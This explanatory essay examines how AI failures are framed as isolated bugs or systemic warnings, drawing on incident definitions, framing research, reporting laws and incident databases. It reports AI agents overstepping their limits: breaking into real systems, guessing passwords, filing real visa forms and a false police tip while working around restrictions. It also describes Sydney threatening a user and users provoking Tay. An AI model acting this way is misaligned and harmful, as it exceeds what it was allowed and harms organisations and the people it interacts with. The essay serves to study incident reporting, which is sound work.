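# How AI failures come to be seen as isolated bugs or as warnings of wider risk

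## What it means to call an AI failure a bug or a warning

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails in public, people may disagree about what exactly failed. Engineers may call the failure a bug, meaning a defect in one piece of software that its makers can repair. Others may blame the company that built or sold the system, and still others may see a warning that many AI systems, including some not yet built, will fail in the same way. Companies, journalists, regulators and researchers have had this argument over automated trading programs, chatbots, self-driving cars and, in 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that broke into other organisations' computers. The facts of a case often support more than one interpretation, and the one people accept affects who has to act and what they have to do.

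Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text. The chain rents the model from an AI developer and has connected it to its own database of drug leaflets. A customer who has missed a dose of her blood thinner asks what to do, and the chatbot gives her the wrong dose. She follows the advice, bleeds internally and spends a week in hospital.

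Suppose also that the chatbot took its answer from a leaflet that was still in the database after the drug's manufacturer had withdrawn it. Suppose the chain's managers had cancelled a planned review by pharmacists so the chatbot could launch a month earlier. And suppose the language model, like the models that rival developers sell, answers in the same assured tone whether its source is good or bad.

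An engineer at the chain will probably start with the leaflet. This is the narrow reading, in which the incident came from a specific fault that somebody can fix where it occurred. The customer's lawyer will start with the cancelled review. This is the company reading, in which the incident came from the decisions of the people who built, tested or deployed the system. An AI safety researcher may care most about the confident tone. This is the systemic reading, in which many AI systems share the cause, so others should be expected to fail in the same way.

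Each reading calls for a different remedy and different people to carry it out. If the problem was the leaflet, a programmer can quickly delete it. If the problem was the managers, deleting the leaflet changes little, because they may well skip the next review too. The customer then needs a court, or a health regulator with the power to make the chain bring its pharmacists back. Fixing the leaflet or the management would not protect customers of the pharmacy across the road, whose chatbot has different leaflets and managers but would answer from a bad source in the same way. To protect them, the developers would have to change their models, or a legislature would have to set tests that every such chatbot must pass.

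These responses can conflict. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined how nine American industries, from aviation to pesticides, collect incident reports. They found that few reporting systems manage both to learn from failures and to hold someone accountable for them, since companies have little reason to volunteer a report to an agency that may fine them for it. The threat of prosecution would likewise discourage firms from giving the candid reports a regulator needs to find out whether other chatbots share the weakness.

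### Incident, hazard and near miss

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has tried to standardise the vocabulary. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out its definitions. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not.

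The customer's week in hospital is therefore an incident. If a pharmacist at the counter had overheard and stopped her, it would have been a near miss. The withdrawn leaflet was a hazard from the day the chatbot went live, even before anyone asked about it.

Under these definitions, harm may come from the development or use of a system, including its misuse, as well as from a malfunction. A system can therefore lead to an AI incident while working as its designers intended, so calling an event an AI incident does not establish that there was a bug. The OECD's further terms grade only the harm. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or serious harm to health, and a disaster disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Neither term indicates how many other systems have the same fault, since a death may result from one mistyped number in one database and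 a near miss that hurt nobody may expose a weakness in every chatbot on the market.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, as the literature on industrial safety does, and they found no agreed definition as of July 2025. The OECD has also changed its usage. Its *Event Registry data* describes the method used for its public monitor of AI failures before November 2024, when an "incident or hazard" might or might not lead to harm and an event that did was called an "accident". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains the current method, in which language models sort news events into incidents and hazards, then sort the individual articles about each event. If two of three articles are labeled "hazard", the event becomes a hazard, regardless of its first label. Totals from different sources are comparable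 only if their definitions match, and the narrower OECD usage is safer because it separates actual harm from harm that nearly happened.

### What a frame contains

The engineer, the lawyer and the researcher may agree on every fact but pick out different ones, and communication scholars call the result a frame. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the definition that fits best here: to frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a certain view of it. A frame can define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In Entman's example, American news coverage that used the "cold war" frame presented civil wars abroad as a problem, identified communist rebels as the cause, judged their actions to be atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

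The pharmacy case divides up like this:

| Reading | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One wrong answer about one drug | A withdrawn leaflet in the database | An honest mistake | Delete the leaflet | The chain's programmers |
| Company | An untested product gave medical advice | Managers cancelled the pharmacists' review | Negligence | Damages, and a compulsory review | A court or a health regulator |
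| Systemic | Chatbots give unreliable advice in a reliable tone | The way language models produce answers | The industry is selling something it cannot yet make safe | Change the models, and test all such chatbots | Developers, standards bodies, a legislature |

Few real statements include every element of a frame that Entman lists, and he did not expect them to. A company that announces "we have fixed the issue" supplies a remedy and implies a cause, but leaves out the judgement. Entman argued that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, because people respond differently when they have little information about the alternatives. This makes the narrow reading hard to challenge, since everything the engineer writes about the leaflet may be accurate and a reader will still not learn that there was ever a review to cancel. Entman also cites the sociologist William Gamson's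 point that a single widely accepted term can convey a whole frame. "Bug" looks like such a term, since anyone who accepts it has already accepted a cause (defective software) and a remedy (repair).

Wording alone can have a large effect on people's choices. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22% did. The experiment is only an analogy for the pharmacy, where the rival accounts select different facts rather than reword the same one. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced any reader, since people bring their own ideas to what they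 read.

### How far the lesson reaches

Whether people see an AI failure as a bug or a warning depends on how far they generalise from it. This scope of generalisation has six levels, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Component** (the leaflet database). The wrong answer disappears when engineers take the leaflet out and comes back when they restore it.
2. **Product** (this chatbot). It also gives wrong answers to questions that have nothing to do with that leaflet.
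3. **Company** (the chain). Internal records show careless decisions, preferably in more than one project.
4. **Class of systems** (chatbots that give medical advice). Chatbots from other companies fail the same test for the same reason.
5. **AI in general.** Systems of quite different design and purpose fail in a recognisably similar way, and somebody can explain why the differences don't matter.
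6. **Future AI.** There is reason to think that the cause will persist or grow as systems become more capable, such as a trend across several generations of models.

Moving from a claim about the company to one about a class of systems changes the subject, from how people ran a business to how a technology behaves, more than it broadens the claim. A lesson about the chain's management would apply to its delivery vans as much as to its chatbot, and would not apply to a careful competitor. Evidence that would settle one claim may therefore be useless for the other.

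People can also reach the upper levels without working up through the lower ones. Wei and Heim apply normal accident theory to general-purpose AI. According to this theory, severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. If the theory is true, it was true before the pharmacy's customer typed her question, so her injury illustrates it but adds very little support. The same caution applies to the sixth level, where writers on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an incident short of catastrophe that makes people take a larger danger seriously. An incident may have that effect even if it is poor evidence of the danger.

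The same failure can be read as both a bug and a warning. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike brought down millions of Windows computers, and technicians had to attend to each one by hand. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Union's financial-stability board, uses the outage to show what can happen when a critical service has very few suppliers. The update was plainly a bug and could be fixed, but fixing it did not change how many organisations relied on the same supplier. Likewise, the pharmacy could be right to delete its leaflet, but the model would still treat bad sources like good ones.

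The company reading combines just as easily with the systemic one. If every chain is rushing out its chatbot to keep up with the others, the same competition that led this company to cancel its review will cause other chatbots to fail, even if their software has nothing in common. But a problem with a shared cause might not be serious, since all chatbots could have the same harmless quirk.

### Three meanings of "systemic"

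The word "systemic" can be confusing here because people in AI safety, finance and European law use it for different things. In the systemic reading of an incident, it refers to a cause that many AI systems share, whether or not they interact. For example, two unconnected chatbots can give the same bad advice because their makers trained them in the same way.

In finance, "systemic" more often suggests failure that spreads. The IMF, BIS and FSB, three international financial bodies, wrote *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) for the G20 governments during the financial crisis. It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the wider economy. Losses can spread by contagion, when one unlucky bank defaults, its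 creditors then cannot pay their own debts, and their creditors lose money in turn.

Systemic risk in finance can also come from shared causes. Cecchetti and colleagues distinguish interconnectedness, where institutions are exposed to one another, from common exposure, where many institutions face the same risk, as in a biological system without diversity. They apply the second idea to AI: if many banks rely on the same model, one flaw in it could make them all fail at once. They add that the tables of who owes what to whom, which supervisors use in traditional stress tests, would capture this danger poorly. In a 2003 definition discussed in the Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009), George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott took correlated movement among most or all of the parts as the sign of systemic risk. Both mechanisms produce such movement, so an observer who sees banks fail together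 can't tell from that alone which one is at work.

The EU AI Act gives the term yet another meaning, a legal one. Its *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health or safety, and it must be able to spread at scale to the businesses and products that build on the model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this definition. Because the definition depends on a model's capabilities and doesn't require a failure, it can apply to a leading model that has never hurt anyone. It can also exclude a defect shared by a thousand products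 built on older, weaker models, even if that defect is systemic in the ordinary sense.

The Act has a separate term, "serious incident", for events that lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health and a few other kinds of damage. The customer's internal bleeding could well qualify. Wei and Heim note that reports of serious incidents go to national regulators, whereas the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Office's new enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The customer's week in hospital could therefore involve two authorities, one examining the harm and the other the model behind it. A journalist who called the case "systemic" might mean something that neither authority is responsible for examining.

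People could place the pharmacy chatbot's failure at any of the six levels, even if the facts about it stayed the same. Evidence of the kind listed above ought to explain some of the changes in how people classify an incident. How much does it explain, and what else leads people to move an incident from one level to the next?

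## How AI failures become known and how the news presents them

Someone has to notice an AI failure before people can debate whether it points to a wider risk, and AI failures can be harder to notice than a car crash. If an AI agent leaves a test environment and gets into a stranger's computer, the developer's only evidence may be a transcript, the log of what the model wrote and did. A large developer can have hundreds of millions of transcripts.

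Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much searching it can take to find AI failures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. In August, while assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across transcripts from tests that also had internet access but that the scan had missed. They included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

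A failure from January became public on 9 September, after Anthropic found it while preparing files for someone else. The number of failures a developer reports depends partly on how hard it looks for them, so ranking companies by their disclosures would penalise the thorough ones.

### What companies have to report

Self-driving cars are subject to the most extensive reporting rules. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car-safety regulator, issued a standing order requiring manufacturers and operators to report serious crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The deadline was initially one day, and a 2025 amendment extended it to five. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has long required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report, within ten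 days, any collision that causes damage, injury or death. It has also collected yearly counts of "disengagements", when the software gives up control or the test driver takes it, which include some near misses.

Both sets of crash rules depend on facts an outsider could check, such as whether the car hit something and whether the system was on, so nobody has to decide first whether the software was to blame. The reports are less useful for finding out why a crash happened, because the federal order let companies claim confidentiality for their written accounts.

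Laws on general-purpose models mostly tie reporting requirements to harm. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the American laws. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, shorten the 15-day limit to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. No federal law clearly requires a report when an agent escapes its test environment.

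SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model and losing control of one, count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the Act limits to single events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met any of these definitions. A report of one that did would go to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the Act exempts such reports from public-records requests, so the public might not hear about the case for some time.

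Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The term covers deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. It doesn't obviously include an agent that enters a company's server and leaves without breaking anything. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding. Whether such intrusions must be reported became a practical question in 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

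This kind of threshold makes sense for holding companies accountable for injuries, but much less for learning what other systems might do, because collecting reports of only severe failures leaves out much of the evidence about whether a failure is isolated or a sign of wider risk. In October 2026, US agencies issued voluntary guidance that also covers near misses.

### Four disclosures in 2026

The cases that American and Australian readers learned about that autumn fell below these thresholds or outside these laws, but they still became public, in different ways and after different delays.

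| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | 23 September (96 days later) | Australia's prime minister |
| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | May | 18 September (about four months later) | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Claude's applications on the US visa website | One in May, 19 in August | 9 October (about five months after the first) | Anthropic, without naming the agency |
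| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October (83 days later) | Anthropic and the police |

The Australian case is the best documented, because a senator asked for the correspondence and the government tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from those documents. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability",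 using an inbox the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. It took nine days from the sending of the email for the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials to know.

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, after 54 days or slightly fewer of being unaware of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach at the UN General Assembly, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response and, as Fischer and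 Presta report, accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first.

Google's case came out through the press, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) gives the details. An outside firm, Irregular, was testing Gemini's hacking skills by having it retrieve information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. The model had internet access, which Irregular had not intended. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in two others it found login details in a public repository and used them. It stopped when it identified the companies as real. Irregular says it had notified the "relevant labs" by late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September.

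According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by *The Verge* and the *Journal*, Google stayed quiet until then because it did not consider the episode "misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. It called the case one of "mistaken identity" and said the model had acted appropriately. This may well be a fair description of what Gemini did. But Google settled on this narrow reading in private and didn't publish the episode as a result, so nobody outside the company could test it.

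They would have had something to test, because Irregular told Sabin that the same security problems lay behind incidents involving other labs' models. The cases therefore had a common cause in how one firm ran its tests, which would matter to all of that firm's customers whether or not Gemini was misaligned.

Anthropic reported its own cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes them in groups, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and calls their real-world impact minimal. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case in which Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that. It filed 20 incomplete applications in all,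 and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and nineteen to August. The department processed none of them. No reporting law with an injury threshold would have covered these applications, and it's hard to say who was harmed, yet a model was still filing them three months after the first, and in greater numbers.

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a police website about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip as someone who might know something. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. This looks like a near miss, because a spam filter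 can't be relied on to catch tips from machines while letting through tips from people, and a detective could have spent days on this one. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes their complaint about a two-month delay.

Hoefer uses this case to distinguish the time since an incident happened from the time since it was discovered. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery. Had it applied, Anthropic would probably have met it, even though its notice came almost twelve weeks after the event, while OpenAI would have missed it in the Medicare case. A 72-hour limit would reduce the delay allowed after discovery but not the two months before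 it, which only a duty to monitor could shorten.

A company that voluntarily discloses a failure also gets to describe it first. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail about each case for the same reason. The Associated Press could therefore report only that Claude had submitted forms to an undisclosed government website. Anthropic did give a more general cause, saying that most of the behaviours were types of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and that it was changing its training in response. This explanation is broader than Google's "mistaken identity", so developers do not always describe their own products' failures as narrowly as they could.

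Governments may also draw broader lessons from a single incident. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, began with the Medicare breach and then examined whether Australia was prepared for AI-driven risks in general.

### How news reports become a database

A researcher checking whether a failure is one of many will probably turn to a public database, and the two best-known ones depend on the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how one, the AI Incident Database, works. Anyone can submit a media report through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. Each incident is a collection of reports about the same event. The database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, if a submitter can make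 a plausible argument for the harm. A handful of people, including some of the editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each, while most other submitters have submitted one.

Its founder, Sean McGregor, took the idea from aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying safer. But specialists investigate air accidents and publish their findings, while a newspaper story about a chatbot rarely explains what went wrong inside it. Other developers therefore can't learn much about how to avoid the same mistake. Richards and colleagues mention an exception. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, a researcher could identify 24 separate sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, because public investigators had written detailed reports on the crash.

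Richards and colleagues downloaded the whole database on 10 March 2025. It held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, or about five reports per incident, with a range of 1 to 58. They sorted the incidents by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed, then read closely the 48 incidents in which someone had formally responded. Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to collect such responses from the companies involved, hoping to get the technical detail that journalists lack, but only 5.8% of new incidents have a response.

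The study found that many incidents in which a big technology company had both built and deployed the system led to few formal responses or none, while deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video) by unknown makers produced the strongest demands for new laws. It found no pattern of companies answering for a failure more often when everyone knew whose product it was. It did find tentative evidence that organisations received more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post. The study acknowledges that journalists and volunteers selected its sample. Its findings suggest that the public record of a failure often ends with the news story and contains no account from the people who know what went wrong.

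The OECD's monitor uses software instead of volunteers. Language models classify news events from around the world as incidents or hazards, as described earlier, and give a reason for each label. One OECD entry, *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), covers a government order. According to the explanation attached to one article, no direct harm had been reported, but the order was a sign of credible future harm through misuse. That is consistent with the OECD's definition of a hazard, but it means the monitor's total is not simply a count of AI failures, since it includes a decision by officials.

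Neither database can show how often AI systems fail. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a count of incidents depends not only on the true rate of harm but also on the number of systems in use, reporting delays and media attention. If the number of self-driving cars doubles and each becomes half as likely to crash, the number of crashes stays the same. If journalists also lose interest in those crashes, the database will record fewer of them.

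Self-driving cars offered a way to check how much this matters, because California's mandatory reports exist alongside the news. Abraham and colleagues borrowed from the way health agencies track epidemics and divided the life of an AI risk into six phases. They used statistics to infer the phase from the AI Incident Database alone, and compared the answers with those from the DMV's data. To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two sources would produce by luck:

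κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The measured kappa was 0.062. If two sources would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.062 would mean they actually agreed about 53% of the time.

The database may still record real crashes, but somebody who used it alone to decide whether the danger was growing or settling down would have done little better than guessing. One likely reason is that newspapers are more interested in a city's first robotaxi collision than in its four-hundredth. The records did contain some usable information, since experts who read the same data found turning points that the statistical analysis had missed. These findings cover only one technology in one state, with unusually good official figures. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found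 a single lasting shift in March 2022, after which their measure of risk stayed 0.43 standard deviations above its earlier level for 43 months. That could reflect a real change in the world, a change in what journalists cover, or both, and there are no official figures like the DMV's to check it against.

### Single cases and wider context

Most people learn about AI failures from news stories about single events rather than from databases, and how a journalist presents the event may affect whom they blame. The classic evidence comes from American television in the 1980s. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic coverage, which presents an issue through a particular case, from thematic coverage, which puts it in a general context. An episodic report on poverty might follow a family that can't pay its heating bill, while a thematic one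 might discuss national poverty rates and cuts to welfare programmes.

Iyengar paid adults to watch a tape of seven news stories, about 20 minutes long. Only one story differed between viewers, with some seeing an episodic version and others a thematic one. Afterwards the viewers explained in their own words what caused the problem and what might reduce it, and Iyengar's team coded whether each answer placed responsibility on individuals or on society. Viewers of thematic stories on poverty mostly held society responsible, citing factors such as the economy or government policy. Viewers of episodic stories were more likely to hold poor people responsible. He found similar effects for crime and terrorism. Framing made little difference for unemployment, because people blamed the economy either way.

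The result matters because Iyengar found that about three-quarters of the terrorism stories on network news between 1981 and 1986, and nearly nine in ten crime stories, were episodic. Each report could be accurate, yet together they drew attention away from causes that no single case would reveal.

Reports of single AI failures could plausibly lead people to blame one product, one company or one careless user, but Iyengar did not test this. His viewers chose between blaming society and blaming a person on the screen. A story about a chatbot has several candidates for blame, and a reader who blames the software itself may already be thinking of other software like it. The unemployment result also calls for caution, since it suggests that episodic coverage has little effect on people who already have a general explanation in mind. Someone who already thinks AI is out of control, for example,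 can fit any single incident into that belief.

News reports often mix the two forms. The Associated Press story on the Philadelphia tip is about one model and one website, but it calls the tip the "latest example" of AI models acting in unintended ways, links it to concern about unchecked agents, and mentions six reports of unexpected behaviour that OpenAI had disclosed the month before. A few sentences like these present one odd incident as part of a larger story, with no new evidence that the cases share a cause.

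Word choice also affects whether a failure looks like an isolated bug or a warning. In the Gemini episode, a model that had internet access by accident looked for a fictional company and found a real one. Google called this "mistaken identity". One headline for Sabin's Axios article called it a "mishap", while another said Google's AI "hacked" three companies. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), a reprint of the *Journal*'s story, used "breakout", which suggests a prisoner escaping, and "first known", which suggests there may be other cases.

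### What content analyses have found

Content analysis provides counts in place of such impressions, although most cover AI news in general. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, coded articles published in five major American papers between 2009 and 2018. Business and technology were the main topics. The articles mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically, and they used episodic framing more often than thematic. The framing result is the closest match to Iyengar's categories, but an episodic article could as easily be about a product launch as about a failure. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, studied eight months of coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from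 industry, about twice as many as from universities. If journalists rely on the same contacts when an AI system fails, the company's explanation will have an advantage over others.

The largest of these studies is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They began with more than 1.2 million links to English-language articles that mentioned AI between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only links from national news outlets with a usable rating of political bias, then tried to download the text. Paywalls and dead links blocked almost three-quarters of these downloads, which left 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries.

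The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that described some effect of AI. The model scored 0.82 when tested on 300 articles that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. It then summarised the 47,731 negative impacts it found in 16,312 articles, so roughly 38% of the sample mentioned at least one harm or risk. Societal risks were the most common category, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. The mix varied with the outlet's political leaning.

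Readers of ordinary AI news have therefore probably seen general claims about AI's effects on society before they hear of any particular failure. But the study's ranking does not separate "impacts" that happened from those that experts fear or politicians assert. It also doesn't show whether reporters blame a broken chatbot, its maker or the technology. The missing paywalled articles could also matter, since many of the outlets with the most reporters charge for access.

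There is less research on coverage of the incidents themselves. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student project at George Washington University, mapped the reports in the AI Incident Database by converting their text into numbers and plotting similar reports near one another. Around 2015 and 2016 there were few reports, and robots, self-driving cars and biased search results stood out. By 2019 attention had moved from robots, whose mishaps affected few people, to systems such as predictive policing. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, reports on language models and deepfakes filled much of the map. Reports on self-driving cars formed a separate cluster throughout.

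Chen and colleagues describe a shift from physical, narrowly targeted incidents to digital ones with broader effects. The topics are plausible, but the axis labels, "targeted" to "broad" and "physical" to "digital", are the students' interpretation of a plot whose axes have no built-in meaning. A dip in 2022 came from the way the database collected reports that year. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* avoids one of these problems by looking at shares of coverage instead of totals. It sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that the shares of some themes grow, some come and go, and some decline. A theme's share can fall even as its number of cases rises, if cases in the other themes rise faster.

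Both analyses track what kinds of incident journalists write about. Readers deciding whether an incident is a bug or a warning would be influenced instead by how often reports mention earlier incidents and whether they give any reason to think the incidents are related. A count of topics can't measure this. Researchers would have to code each report for the cause it names and the other cases it cites.

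## How companies explained chatbot failures

When a chatbot insults its users or praises Hitler, the company that runs it is usually the first to explain why. Outsiders have trouble checking the explanation because the company holds the code, training data and logs. The company can often choose among several explanations that fit what the public has seen.

The political scientist Deborah Stone worked out a way to sort such explanations in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, an article in *Political Science Quarterly* (1989). Stone argued that people in politics compete to attach a cause to a problem, because the cause decides who takes the blame and who has to act. Two questions separate her four causal stories: did anyone's will guide the action that led to the harm, and did anyone intend the result? The pharmacy chatbot that gave a customer the wrong dose could fit any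 of them, depending on the facts:

| Causal story | Willed action? | Intended result? | Who takes the blame | Remedy | Pharmacy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | No | No | Nobody | Repair, and help for the victim | A power cut corrupts the leaflet database |
| Intended harm | Yes | Yes | Whoever meant to do it | Punishment, and protection from others like them | A saboteur puts the withdrawn leaflet back |
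| Inadvertent harm | Yes | No | People who were careless or ignorant | More care, better testing | Managers cancel the review to launch early |
| Mechanical cause | No, a machine or an obedient person carries it out | Yes | Whoever designed the machine or gave the orders | A new design or new orders | The chatbot answers from any leaflet it finds, as its programmers specified |

One event can produce two of these stories. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, gives the example of Hawaii's false missile warning in 2018. Human error set off the alert, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. The story can also change over the years. *Measles, Media and Memory* found that newspapers first treated measles as an accident of nature, then blamed people who didn't understand vaccination and politicians who cut budgets, and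 finally blamed people who deliberately spread misinformation.

Chatbots fit awkwardly into Stone's scheme. Its mechanical causes include things that humans have "designed, programmed, or trained", which describes a language model well, but a chatbot's makers rarely intend the reply that gets them into trouble. A company can therefore stress that nobody chose the reply, while its critics can stress that the company chose how to train the model.

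### Tay and the users who provoked it

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter in March 2016, and it soon posted tweets denying the Holocaust. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours of the launch, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". PCWorld reported that he also admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. His explanation combines two of Stone's stories, deliberate harm by the attackers and carelessness by Microsoft. But Lee admitted only a little carelessness, because the oversight concerned one attack and Microsoft had, he wrote, prepared for many other kinds of abuse.

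Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many observers believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it learned the phrases as well as repeating them. If so, the cause was closer to a mechanical one, because Tay was built to learn from strangers. Blocking the attackers would not have solved that for long. The BBC's *Tay* largely accepted Microsoft's version, reporting that the chatbot's views came from "nurture, not nature" and that people on the internet can be cruel. The joke about nurture supports the rival explanation just as well, because Microsoft had chosen to let strangers teach Tay.

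Microsoft's fix was to take its chatbot Tay offline. Days later the company accidentally switched it back on during testing, and Tay posted that it was smoking drugs in front of the police before Microsoft removed it again. Microsoft had not yet announced a finished repair, so this second failure doesn't show that one had failed.

### Sydney and the long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to its search engine, Bing. Users soon got it to reveal its internal code name, Sydney. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, the chatbot wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It insisted to another user that the year was 2022 and scolded him for disagreeing. It also threatened Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions.

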